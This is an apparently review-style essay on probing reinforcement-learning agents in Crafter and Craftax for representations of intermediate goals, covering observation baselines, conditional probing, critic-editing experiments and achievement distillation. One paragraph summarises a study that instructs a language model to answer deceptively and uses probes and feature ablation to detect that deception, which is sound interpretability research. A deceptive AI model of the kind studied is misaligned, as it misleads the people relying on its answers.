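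Allchin's experiments are a clear case of decoding memory of past symbols rather than a target. The agents see a sequence of symbols, some of which they choose themselves, and the probe decodes the state of a hidden machine that the symbols drive. In one task this state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which a network can track by keeping a running count but can't tell from the latest symbol alone. A recurrent network trained directly on the states predicted them perfectly, which gave Allchin a ceiling for judging the agents. A similar network trained on next-target labels would show how predictable the next target is at all, given that it can depend on chance encounters with cows.

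For agents with memory, the researcher should therefore also train a probe on recent observations and actions, to test whether the hidden state contains more than a record of the last few steps. If the agent has walked left for six steps towards a tree, those six frames are enough to predict "wood". When this baseline does as well as the hidden state, the result is again ambiguous, because an agent that has chosen the tree and kept it as a target will also walk left for six steps. The comparison is most informative before the agent's movements reveal its choice.

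Giving the baseline a longer history doesn't solve the problem completely, because the hidden state is a function of its fixed starting value and everything the agent has observed and done since the episode began. A perfect probe on the full history would therefore match any probe on the hidden state, even if the agent stored an explicit plan. It is better to add particular facts to the baseline, such as the map the agent has seen and the achievements it has unlocked, and check whether the hidden state still improves the prediction.

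### Why a tie settles little

A probe on the agent's activations sometimes does no better than a linear probe on the observation, as happened in a Craftax experiment with next-target labels. Such a tie doesn't show that the agent represents a subgoal, since the observation alone predicts the label equally well, but it doesn't rule that out either. An agent may compute "stone next" and use it to choose every move, but if a pickaxe and nearby stone are enough to predict the same label, both probes will succeed. The agent may also represent the target in a nonlinear form or in another layer. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes more generally that a negative result shows only that a property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

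Two probes can also have the same total score but be right about different moments. Suppose 80 of 100 moments have an obvious next target and 20 don't. The observation probe gets all 80 of the obvious ones right and 4 of the others, while the activation probe gets 68 of the obvious ones and 16 of the others. Both score 84, but the activation probe is far better on the moments without an obvious target, which are the ones that matter here.

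Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a remedy. They train one probe on the baseline and the activations together and another on the baseline alone, and take the difference:

score(O and H) − score(O)

The comparison then measures what the activations add to O, without penalizing them for omitting what O already supplies. In the invented case, a combined probe that got the 80 obvious moments and 16 of the others right would score 96, a gain of 12, whereas plain subtraction gives 0. In ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the input layer for the first layer above it and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent drop came from losing information that the input layer already had.

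For a Craftax agent, conditional probing with linear probes still measures what is easy to read, so the gain can be positive even for an agent without memory, where I(G;H|O) is exactly zero. The gain is closer to I(G;H|O) when the probes are flexible and have plenty of data.

### Reading a set of results

The accuracies below are invented. The probe predicts which item the agent will gather next, with seven possible classes, and is tested on episodes that were not used to train it.

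| Probe | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "stone" | none | 41 |
| Linear, labels exchanged between episodes | trained agent's activations | 43 |
| Linear | untrained network's activations | 68 |
| Linear | current observation | 70 |
| Linear | trained agent's activations | 78 |
| Nonlinear | current observation | 79 |
| Nonlinear | current observation and activations | 85 |
| Nonlinear | last 16 observations and actions | 83 |
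| Nonlinear | last 16 observations and actions, and activations | 85 |

For both kinds of agent, the 43 per cent figure shows that progress through the episode indicates very little about the intermediate goal. The ten-point difference between the untrained and trained networks comes from training.

Suppose first that the agent has no memory. The rise from 70 to 78 then means that the encoder has made the next item easier to read. The rise from 79 to 85 can't come from new information, because the activations are computable from the observation. Either the nonlinear observation probe was too small or had too little data, or something leaked between training and testing. A better observation probe should reach about 85. The 83 per cent from recent history has a different explanation. The agent can't remember earlier frames, but they show parts of the map that are now off the screen and that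 it may be about to walk into, so they can still help predict what it will do next.

The probe scores 78 on the activations alone and 79 on the observation alone, but 85 on the two combined. If the agent has memory, the extra six points may be information it has carried forward, which a comparison of only 78 with 79 would miss. The observation baseline could also be too weak, so the researcher should first try to improve it. A probe given recent history reaches 83 without the agent's activations. The remaining two points could come from a stored target, a lake seen 50 steps ago or an achievement unlocked 300 steps ago, or they could be noise if the test set has few episodes. They are the only part of the table that is hard to explain by the current screen or the last few steps, and they are still weak evidence of a subgoal.

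### Information that the agent may not use

Even a large and well-controlled excess shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They ranked 16,384 of these features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

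Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A researcher who edits a Crafter agent and sees the probe switch from "stone" to "water" has therefore not yet shown any effect on the agent.

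The model did use the probe's direction, since removing it entirely flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. But the features most closely aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that most affect the answers. Choosing features by both activity and alignment flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for alignment alone. These figures come mainly from one layer of one language model, so we cannot use them to estimate the gap in a game-playing agent.

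The fitting procedure can create a gap as well, particularly for quantities such as health or food that researchers predict by regression. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compare ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If one describes the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the label, σ² is how much the activations vary along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, and a nearly constant one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0002. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 2, so the probe relies mostly on the nearly constant direction. With λ/n = 0.1 they become 0.24 and 0.002.

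Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in a small transformer that predicts symbols generated by a hidden three-state process. On held-out data, the probe without a penalty had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's output. Changing them along the ridge probe's directions did affect the output, mostly as intended. In Llama-2-7B, where the label was a person's year of birth, a held-out test did reveal the problem. The error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. So testing on new episodes is necessary but may not reveal that a probe relies on a direction the network doesn't use. The theory covers regression, and Emneby and colleagues leave classifiers, the usual choice for next-target labels, to later work.

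Allchin's result is the closest to a Crafter agent, because it concerns recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a task that rewards sequences ending in 101, probes predicted the hidden machine's state with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class. Allchin then edited the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the correct one for the edited state. Across five training runs, it did so in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random edit of the same size. In two of the runs, the edit worked no better than a random one.

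## Inventory, health and hunger: whether the agent uses what it can see

Inventory, health and hunger are the easiest variables to decode from an agent in a crafting game. But the agent receives them as input at every step, so a successful probe is weak evidence that it uses them. Matthews and colleagues define Craftax's symbolic observation to include one tenth of the food level and one tenth of the square root of the wood count. An agent with a food level of 6 and nine pieces of wood therefore receives 0.6 and 0.3. A linear probe can recover the food level from this input by multiplying by 10, and could probably recover it from an untrained network's activations too.

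Accurate decoding is also a poor guide to how well a system uses a variable. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict PushT, a simulated task in which a planner uses the predictions to push a T-shaped block into place. In four of the networks, linear probes explained 89 or 90 per cent of the variation in the task's state, but the planner's success rate ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. Probing did detect the problem in a fifth network, whose representation had collapsed. The probe failed completely on that network, and the planner's success rate was 2.0 per cent.

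Researchers can get stronger evidence by hiding the variable and testing whether the agent keeps track of it. They can also test whether the variable changes how the agent values other things, such as whether it values a lake more when it is thirsty.

### Hiding the display

Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, compared a memoryless PPO agent with a recurrent one in Crafter, with and without the inventory display in the image. They used the Crafter score, which averages the success rates of the 22 achievements on a logarithmic scale so that progress on rare achievements counts for more. With the display, the two agents scored 10.3 and 10.4. Without it, the memoryless agent scored 6.9 and the recurrent one 7.7.

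The drop shows that both agents relied on the display. Stanić and colleagues call it a "scratchpad" for the memoryless agent, which can see from an iron pickaxe on the screen that it has finished that part of the game. The recurrent agent's lead of 0.8 without the display is about four times its standard error over ten training runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. Stanić and colleagues suggest that the recurrent agent learned to remember its achievements, though imperfectly.

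They did not probe for this memory, but their setting would suit a probe well. The current screen would contain almost no information about how much wood the agent holds, so the observation baseline should do badly. If a probe on the hidden state did well, the agent would have kept count. That would be much better evidence than a probe reading a number the agent had copied from the input, although it would not show what goal the agent is collecting the wood for.

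### Few direct tests in crafting games

No published study appears to have trained probes for inventory, health or hunger on an agent in Crafter, Craftax or Minecraft. Comparable work exists for simpler games, but on networks that simulate the games rather than play them. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used probes to decode object positions and scores from two such networks trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions also changed the networks' predictions.

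In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a VPT agent trained with rewards to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The agent has a memory of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. By default, Minecraft shows only one row of the inventory, and the player has to open a menu to see the rest. The agent still played well when its items were in slots that only the menu shows, which Jucys and colleagues take as a sign that it uses its memory of earlier frames. When they reset that memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. But resetting the memory removes far more than information about the inventory, so the failure doesn't show that the agent had stored its items there.

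Jucys and colleagues also put an iron pickaxe in the agent's hand and placed the agent in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which carried 20 times the tree's reward. It went for the tree in one run and the ore in the next. The agent samples its actions from the probabilities it computes, so two runs provide very little evidence.

In another test, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. It took more than 500 further episodes for this to happen again, and in most of the others the agent used the logs to craft and carried on with the game. So its behaviour usually depended on the inventory. It may have been pursuing a table or following a learned rule like "if holding logs, craft". They describe these experiments as anecdotes, not as proof of a mechanism.

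### Editing one feature of a state

Naderi and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on the memoryless PPO agent they trained in Craftax-Classic. They edited the agent's symbolic input and recorded the critic's value, without training a probe. This avoids one problem with probes, because the value is the network's own output and no extra classifier can supply the answer.

They froze the agent, recorded 10,000 new episodes and used the following procedure for each test.

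1. Select recorded states with a chosen property, such as the agent being about to collect a diamond.
2. Make several copies of each state that differ in one or two features, such as whether the agent has an iron pickaxe, and keep everything else the same.
3. Use the rules of the game to predict how the values of the copies should be ordered.
4. Run the critic on every copy, and count the state as a success only if the whole predicted ordering holds.
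5. Divide the number of successes by the number of states.

Only the ordering of the values counts, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. In the diamond test, requiring a difference of more than 0.00001 did not change the success rate.

| What the critic should value most | States | Success (%) | Rough chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-game inventory rather than late-game inventory, in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.1 | 25 to 50 |
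| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together, rather than one or neither | 3,483 | 95.61 | 25 |
| Iron and a stone pickaxe together, rather than one or neither | 6,567 | 87.67 | 25 |
| A ripe plant rather than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31 | 50 |
| Water in view, most of all when health and the water level are both low | 9,473 | 82.25 | 23 |
| A cow in view, most of all when health and the food level are both low | 9,692 | 83.24 | 23 |

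The chance levels assume that the critic orders the copies at random. With four copies, a given one comes first a quarter of the time. The inventory test makes two comparisons, which would both succeed 25 per cent of the time if they were independent and 50 per cent if they always agreed. In the water and food tests, a particular one of four differences must be both the largest and positive. The probability of this is 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23 per cent.

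All six results are far above these levels. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either way, but they account only for variation in which episodes Naderi and colleagues recorded. All the results come from one training run, and another run might produce a critic that behaves differently.

### Inventory as a record of rewards already collected

For the inventory test, Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of two states from each episode, one 20 per cent of the way through and the other 80 per cent. The late-game inventory lowered the value in both scenes for 89.1 per cent of pairs. Excluding the 100 pairs with identical inventories, which could not show this effect, the rate is just under 90 per cent.

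This makes sense for an agent without memory, even though a better-equipped player can do more, because an iron sword in the inventory also shows that the reward for making one is no longer available. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the agent had collected nearly every achievement by step 300, and the value stayed close to zero until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

The critic therefore uses the inventory largely to estimate how much reward is left. If wood and stone affected its estimate only as means to later rewards, adding them should raise the value. But an item can both show that one reward has already been collected and make another possible, and swapping whole inventories changes both factors at once.

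A more specific edit could separate the two effects. Suppose the agent has an iron pickaxe, wood and coal, but no iron sword. The pickaxe already shows that the agent has collected iron, so adding one piece of iron to the inventory gives no new evidence that a reward has already been earned. If the added iron raises the critic's value estimate, and raises it less when the agent already has the sword, the critic has probably learned that iron is useful for making one.

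### The pickaxe and the diamond

Naderi and colleagues use the diamond test to argue that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectible. They made four versions of each state, with or without the diamond and with or without the iron pickaxe. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would assign a high value to a visible diamond whether or not the agent could mine it.

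The predicted ordering does not quite show that the critic connects the two objects, because a critic could produce it by valuing each one separately. For example, suppose a critic adds 0.3 to the value for a diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe. The version with both gets 0.4, which is higher than 0.3 for the diamond alone or 0.1 for the pickaxe alone. If the pickaxe instead lowered the value by 0.1, the version with both would get 0.2, which is less than the diamond alone.

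The inventory results suggest that items often lower the value. If so, the critic must have learned something about the combination of diamond and pickaxe to give it the highest value. A direct test would check whether the diamond adds more to the value with the pickaxe than without it.

Naderi and colleagues did rule out another explanation, that the agent without its pickaxe might make a new one and then mine the diamond. They excluded the 21 states in which it held the necessary materials, and excluded 3,281 states from the iron test for the same reason.

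Naderi and colleagues' method fails for stone. The critic typically assigns a lower value to a state with stone in view when the agent has a wooden pickaxe than when it doesn't, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. They attribute this to stone being so common that the inventory effect outweighs the effect of seeing it. The critic may still have learned that collecting stone requires a pickaxe, but this test can't detect it.

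The diamond states also come from the step immediately before the agent collected its first diamond and received the reward, when it was already facing the diamond and had the right tool. The plant test is similar because in every state the agent's next action was to eat the ripe plant. Changing only that plant to an unripe one lowered the value by 0.652 on average.

A critic needs to learn these dependencies to predict reward, and learning them does not require a target. The value would be high for an agent with a pickaxe beside a diamond even if the agent was about to turn away and fight a zombie. If the agent could go to either a diamond or a lake, the critic's single number would not show which it will choose. Evidence about a subgoal would have to come from earlier in the chain, such as states where a diamond is in view but the agent still has to find iron for the pickaxe. The critic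 might then value iron more because of the diamond, but even that would not show that the policy had adopted iron as its target.

### When water is worth more

The water and food tests are the best evidence in the study that the critic represents a need. Naderi and colleagues selected states five steps before the agent drank, with water in view. They set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and made one copy with the water left in place and another with grass instead. For health h and water level r, the advantage of having water in view is

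Δ(h, r) = V(h, r, water) − V(h, r, grass)

where V is the critic's value. The test succeeds if

Δ(2, 0) > max{0, Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0), Δ(9, 9)}

In an invented example, the critic gives an agent with health 2 and water level 0 a value of 1.4 with the lake in view and 0.9 without it, so the lake adds 0.5. At water level 9, the values are 1.7 and 1.6, so the lake adds only 0.1. A critic that added a fixed bonus for visible water and subtracted a fixed amount for thirst would fail the test, because the lake would add the same amount in all four conditions. To pass, the critic must combine the agent's state with what is in view, which it can't do just by copying the water level.

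The overall success rates of 82.25 and 83.24 per cent understate how reliably the critic responds to thirst and hunger, because the test also requires both to matter more at low health. At health 2, water was worth more at water level 0 than at 9 in 98.47 per cent of states, and a cow was worth more at food level 0 than at 9 in 99.82 per cent. Most failures came from comparing health 2 with health 9. A visible resource was worth more at health 2 in 85.63 per cent of states when the agent had no water and 83.53 per cent when it had no food.

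Some edited states could never occur in the game, and the critic's values for them may be arbitrary. For example, the inventory swap can put an agent with no pickaxe in a tunnel that it could only have dug with one. The replacements aren't neutral either, since the agent can mine the stone that replaces a diamond and walk across the grass that replaces a lake. The recordings contain more than nine million steps, so researchers could look for unedited states that nearly match the edited ones and check whether their values follow the same order.

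Selecting states just before a success causes a further problem. The water test includes only moments when the agent was about to drink, so it leaves out those when the agent was thirsty, saw a lake and went elsewhere. If the critic responded less to thirst at the omitted moments, the reported success rate would be too high for the agent's play as a whole.

### From a need to an action

The critic doesn't choose the agent's actions, and if its network is separate from the policy's, it can represent thirst without the policy doing so. Naderi and colleagues don't say in their text whether they used separate networks.

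Separate policy and critic encoders can hold very different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents with shared and separate encoders on Procgen, a collection of small video games. Among other things, they measured how much information the activations contain for telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones. Compared with a shared encoder, this information was 96 per cent lower in a separate policy encoder and 324 per cent higher in a separate critic encoder. Information about future reward was 37 per cent higher in the policy encoder and 41 per cent higher in the critic encoder. A separate policy may therefore lack much of the critic's information about how the game develops, but it is less likely to lack information about value.

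Even a separate critic influences what the policy learns. PPO makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic affects which parts of the environment the agent explores during training. The critic in Craftax-Classic could have helped train a policy that drinks when thirsty without the policy computing the value of a lake.

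The agent's deaths provide some evidence about the policy itself. The agent ended 69.0 per cent of recorded episodes by walking into lava. Just before these deaths, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2 per cent of cases, though its health was still full in 57.2 per cent. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the reward rule, which penalises the agent 0.9 for losing nine points of health to thirst but nothing for dying in lava. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

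The agent may be acting on a need when it enters lava, but this is very different from going to a lake. The 99.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often one of these levels is that low at other moments late in an episode. The critic's value was negative in only 71.84 per cent of the states just before the agent entered lava. In the rest, it predicted no loss from continuing to play, so avoiding a predicted loss can't explain those deaths.

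Researchers could test the policy more directly by applying the same edits and recording its action probabilities. They could take a state with a lake to the left and a cow equally near to the right, set the water level to 0 and the food level to 9, then swap them. If the agent becomes less likely to step left, the levels affect its actions as well as the critic's value. A reactive policy that heads for whichever resource the agent lacks most would also pass this test, and would turn around as soon as food became the more urgent need. But a recurrent agent that had already chosen the lake might keep walking towards it for a few more steps.

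## The next achievement or item: experiments in Crafter and Craftax

A critic that values a lake more when the agent is thirsty doesn't show what the agent is aiming for. Two studies tested this more directly by training linear probes to predict what an agent would unlock, gather or make next. In Crafter, Moon and colleagues found that a PPO agent's encoder contains some information about the next achievement. Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* (2025) reports that in Craftax, probes on the observation predicted the labels as well as probes on the agent's activations did. Bush, who also led the Sokoban study, concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

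### A probe for the next achievement

Moon and colleagues' PPO agent chooses each action from a single image and has no memory. Its encoder turns the image into 1,024 activations, which feed both the policy and the critic. Enlarging the network and normalising some of its internal quantities raised PPO's Crafter score, measured after one million training steps, from 8.17 to 15.60 per cent. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play, scored 14.77 per cent. PPO has no planning component, so Moon and colleagues wanted to know what the encoder had learned.

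Moon and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 22 achievements came next in recorded episodes. The classifier was right for 44.9 per cent of the test states, and the median probability it gave to the correct achievement was 0.240. They inferred that the encoder's representations are not strongly correlated with the next achievement, and that the agent may struggle to produce good sequences of actions towards a specific goal.

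The classifier predicts the next achievement of the separate expert whose play they recorded, although they describe the agent as able to predict its next achievement "to some extent". The classifier's low confidence could mean that the activations lack the information, but it could equally mean that the next achievement depends on chance, or that the expert chose differently from how the PPO agent would have.

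### How much 44.9 per cent shows

Guessing at random among the 22 achievements would be right 4.5 per cent of the time, but that baseline is too low. Each step is labelled with the next achievement the expert unlocks, so achievements that take longer to reach label many more steps. Suppose an expert unlocks eleven achievements in its first 110 steps and a twelfth at step 200. The twelfth is then the label for 90 of the 200 steps, or 45 per cent. If the same achievement came last in most episodes, a classifier that always predicted it would do about as well as the probe. Moon and colleagues do not report how common the most frequent label was.

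They also report no probe on an untrained encoder or on the observation itself, and such comparisons can matter a lot. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) trained linear probes on the features of PPO agents that had played Atari games for 50 million frames, and these features did poorly compared with the baselines. The paper calls the result preliminary, and it concerns the current state, not future events. But a PPO agent's features can evidently support some decoding and still be worse than simple alternatives.

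Moon and colleagues also don't say whether they kept whole episodes together when they drew the 50,000 training states and the test states. If they drew the states at random, about 93 per cent of the test states had a training state within five steps, usually with the same label. The classifier has 22,550 parameters, enough to memorise a good deal about the training states, so its accuracy in worlds it had never seen could be lower than 44.9 per cent.

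Other features of the study may have lowered the accuracy. The expert had trained with Moon and colleagues' improved method, which unlocks more achievements per episode than plain PPO, so some recorded states come from parts of the game that the PPO agent rarely reached. The discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 20 steps away is weighted at 36 per cent and one 100 steps away at 0.6 per cent. Training to predict value therefore does little to make the encoder represent a distant achievement. The accuracy would be easier to interpret if we knew how it changes with the number of steps left before the achievement. If the probe succeeds mainly in the last few steps, it may only be detecting a cow or a tree in front of the agent.

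### Training the encoder to predict achievements

Because the confidence was low, Moon and colleagues trained the encoder directly on the next achievement. Their method, achievement distillation, doesn't need the achievements' names. The agent gets a reward each time it unlocks an achievement, so the recorded rewards show when it unlocked each one.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent plays and learns with PPO for eight rounds of 4,096 steps each, and its episodes are stored. In the second, the encoder trains on the stored episodes six times. A run of one million steps includes about 30 of these cycles.

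1. Find the steps at which the agent unlocked an achievement. Represent each achievement by the encoder's output just after that step minus its output just before, scaled to length 1. When the agent mines its first coal, for example, the difference can reflect the coal that has appeared in the inventory.
2. Pick a moment in the episode. Combine the encoder's output at that moment with the action taken and the vector for the previous achievement, and pass the result through a small network to get another vector of length 1.
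3. Pick a second moment at random from the same episode and compute its vector in the same way.
4. Adjust the encoder so that the first moment's vector becomes more similar to the vector for its next achievement than the second moment's vector is.

Let u be the vector for the first moment, w the vector for the random moment and v the vector for the first moment's next achievement. The training penalty is

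−ln[exp(u·v/λ) / (exp(u·v/λ) + exp(w·v/λ))]

where u·v measures similarity, from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones, and λ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences. This is a contrastive loss, which means that the network learns by comparing a correct match with another candidate. As an invented example, take λ = 0.5, with a similarity of 0.6 for the correct match and 0.2 for the random moment. The fraction is 0.69 and the penalty 0.37. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.83 and the penalty falls to 0.18.

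An encoder could reduce this penalty by relying on details specific to one world, such as a lake near the place where the agent first found coal. A second contrastive loss therefore makes the vectors for the same achievement similar across episodes. The method is not given the achievements' names, so it first matches them between episodes using partial optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference between vectors and can leave some achievements unpaired.

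In a talk, Moon and colleagues illustrate this by matching three achievements from one episode with four from another. The strongest matches are 0.81, 0.57 and 0.84, all above the cut-off of 0.5, and they pair the first episode's achievements with the first, second and fourth of the other. The other episode's third achievement stays unpaired. In an example with real episodes, the procedure used the plain PPO encoder and paired defeating a zombie with eating a cow, but found no match for collecting wood. The pairs were correct when it used the encoder trained by distillation.

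During the second phase, extra penalties discourage changes in the agent's action probabilities and the critic's value estimates. The encoder can therefore learn to represent the next achievement more clearly while the agent keeps acting almost as before. The policy can use the new representation when PPO training resumes, but a better probe score doesn't show that it does.

Moon and colleagues also give the policy and the critic the vector for the previous achievement. This vector serves as a small memory of some of the history that Crafter's screen doesn't show. The probe uses only the encoder's output, so the added vector doesn't directly improve the probe's accuracy.

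### What distillation changed

After distillation, the probe's accuracy was 73.6 per cent and its median confidence was 0.752. The Crafter score rose from 15.60 to 21.79 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The agent collected iron in more than 3 per cent of episodes, 20 times as often as DreamerV3.

Moon and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to see how much each contributed to the score.

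| Version | Crafter score (%) | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 15.60 | 1.66 |
| With prediction of the next achievement | 19.02 | 1.65 |
| With matching across episodes as well | 20.36 | 1.79 |
| With the previous achievement as memory as well | 21.79 | 1.37 |

Prediction made the largest difference, 3.42 points, more than four times its standard error. The gains from matching and memory are less certain because each is about twice its standard error or slightly less.

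The two rises may mean that the agent plays better because it represents its next achievement. But the same training could also teach the encoder to recognise coal, tables and zombies more reliably, which would improve both the probe and the play even if the policy never used anything like a target. Moon and colleagues give no probe results for the intermediate versions, and they don't compare distillation with an equally long second phase that trains the encoder on something unrelated to achievements.

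The method did help in other settings. It raised the success rate in Heist, a game about finding keys to open locks, from 29.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it nearly doubled the Crafter score of an agent trained with a different algorithm. These results strengthen the case that the method improves training, but they don't show why it works.

Part of the increase in probe accuracy may come from the choice of expert, which was also trained with distillation, though from a different random start. The distilled agent probably behaves more like this expert than the PPO agent does, and has probably seen more of the same situations. Taking the labels from each agent's own play would remove this advantage.

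The 73.6 per cent is a different kind of evidence from the 44.9 per cent, because distillation trained the encoder to represent the next achievement and plain PPO did not. Even so, distillation trains the encoder only to predict. If a cow stands in front of the agent, the encoder can reduce its penalty by representing "eat cow next", whether or not the agent came to that spot for the cow.

### Four targets in Craftax

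Bush wanted to find the goal an agent was pursuing and replace it with another. He reasoned that an agent with a general ability to pursue goals might keep track of its current goal in its activations, where a probe could detect it.

His agent was a Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), a transformer that processes a store of past observations along with the present one, so unlike the PPO agent in Crafter, it could remember things that had left the screen. It had about 5 million parameters, received the symbolic observation, and trained with PPO for one billion steps in the full Craftax game. Bush chose this design because it had the best results in Craftax at the time.

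Bush trained linear probes to predict the next achievement, the next item gathered, the next item crafted and the next square the agent would interact with. All four labels describe the agent's own later play, not an expert's. For each label, he trained a second linear probe on the raw observation.

The probes on the activations were highly accurate, but so were the probes on the observation. Bush explains that the observation, which includes the inventory, often makes it clear what to do next.

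He takes the probe results to mean that the agent "does not reason by linearly representing the above goals". In his discussion he goes further, writing that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent therefore doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. He also failed to redirect the agent by steering with the probes' directions, although transplanting a small share of retrained weights did change what it pursued.

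### Testing the conclusion

The activations of an agent without memory can't contain any information about the next target that the observation lacks. The GTrXL has memory, so it could have chosen between two equally attractive trees ten steps earlier and stored the choice. A probe on its activations could then have predicted the target better than a probe on the observation. If the agent often made such choices and stored them in a form that a linear probe can read, Bush's comparison should have shown a gap. The two probes tied, which is some evidence against that possibility.

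Such choices may be rare, and the more accurate the observation probe is, the less a stored target can raise accuracy averaged over all steps. Suppose the observation determines the next item at 95 per cent of steps, and the observation probe gets all of these right and half of the others. Its accuracy is then 97.5 per cent. Even if the agent always stored its choice, a probe on its activations could score at most 2.5 points higher. If the activations showed, say, how much wood the agent holds slightly less well than the observation does, the activation probe would lose a few points on other steps and the gap would disappear.

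Craftax's tool order often determines the label for the next item crafted, even when the crafting is far in the future. For example, if the agent has no pickaxe, the first one it makes will be wooden. The label for the next square is probably the best of the four, but the agent's choice matters only when several squares are about equally convenient, and Bush's result doesn't separate those moments from the rest.

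Bush's stronger conclusion also depends on having probed the right activations in the right way. In the model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, the accuracy of probes for the expert's subgoal jumped halfway through the network, so probing only an early layer would have missed most of the signal. Those results are averages over ten training runs, so the difference between layers is unlikely to be an accident of one network. Bush does not specify a layer, and he describes no nonlinear probe or combined probe on the observation and the activations.

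"No additional information" also doesn't imply "no explicit goals". The agent's activations presumably contain no more information about its wood count than the observation does, but that doesn't mean the agent doesn't represent its wood count. Likewise, the agent could represent a target that it works out from the screen, even if its activations contain no more information about that target than the screen does.

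The probes support Bush's first conclusion better than his second. The agent had the memory to keep a target, but the probes found none that was linearly readable beyond what the observation already shows. It is still unknown whether the agent computes a target from the observation.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a probe's score.

| | Moon and colleagues | Bush |
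|---|---|---|
| Game | Crafter | Craftax |
| Agent's input | image | symbolic observation |
| Agent's memory | none (previous achievement after distillation) | store of past observations |
| Training steps | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Whose play supplied the labels | a separate expert | the agent itself |
| Observation baseline | none reported | linear probe |
| Probe accuracy | 44.9%, or 73.6% after distillation | high, with a similar baseline |

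The experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference made the Craftax probes more accurate. But the results don't contradict each other. The 44.9 per cent measures how well a linear probe can predict the next achievement from the activations. The Craftax result compares such a measurement with how well the same kind of probe does from the observation. An encoder can contain information about the next achievement even if a probe can predict it equally well or better from the observation.

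The Crafter study contains an indirect observation baseline. The distilled encoder has the same architecture as the plain PPO encoder, and its only input is the same image. Together with the linear classifier, it amounts to a nonlinear probe on the observation, and it is right 73.6 per cent of the time. Unless leakage between neighbouring frames explains the difference, the expert's next achievement can be predicted much better from the current image than by a linear probe on the plain PPO agent's activations. So in both games, the activations of an ordinary PPO agent predicted the next target no better than the observation could.

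A linear probe can use a symbolic observation much more easily than pixels, so the choice of baseline input could change the conclusion about the same agent. The agent could appear to represent its next target if a probe on its activations is compared with one on pixels, but the two probes could perform equally well if the baseline uses symbolic observations.

In an earlier Crafter experiment, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained separate predictors for different categories of achievement without using the agent's hidden activations. Their outputs kept rising until the agent obtained an achievement, then dropped immediately. This shows that a network can learn to track an approaching achievement from a record of the agent's play. That record included the agent's action probabilities as well as its observations, actions and rewards, so the predictors are not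 a pure observation baseline.

### Later work

Neither probing study in Crafter or Craftax appears to have a published replication as of October 2026. The closest later work is the study of the critic by Naderi and colleagues, which includes no next-target probes but helps explain why observation probes do so well. Like their critic, a probe on the observation can use the displayed inventory as a record of progress, and it can predict what comes next from that record.

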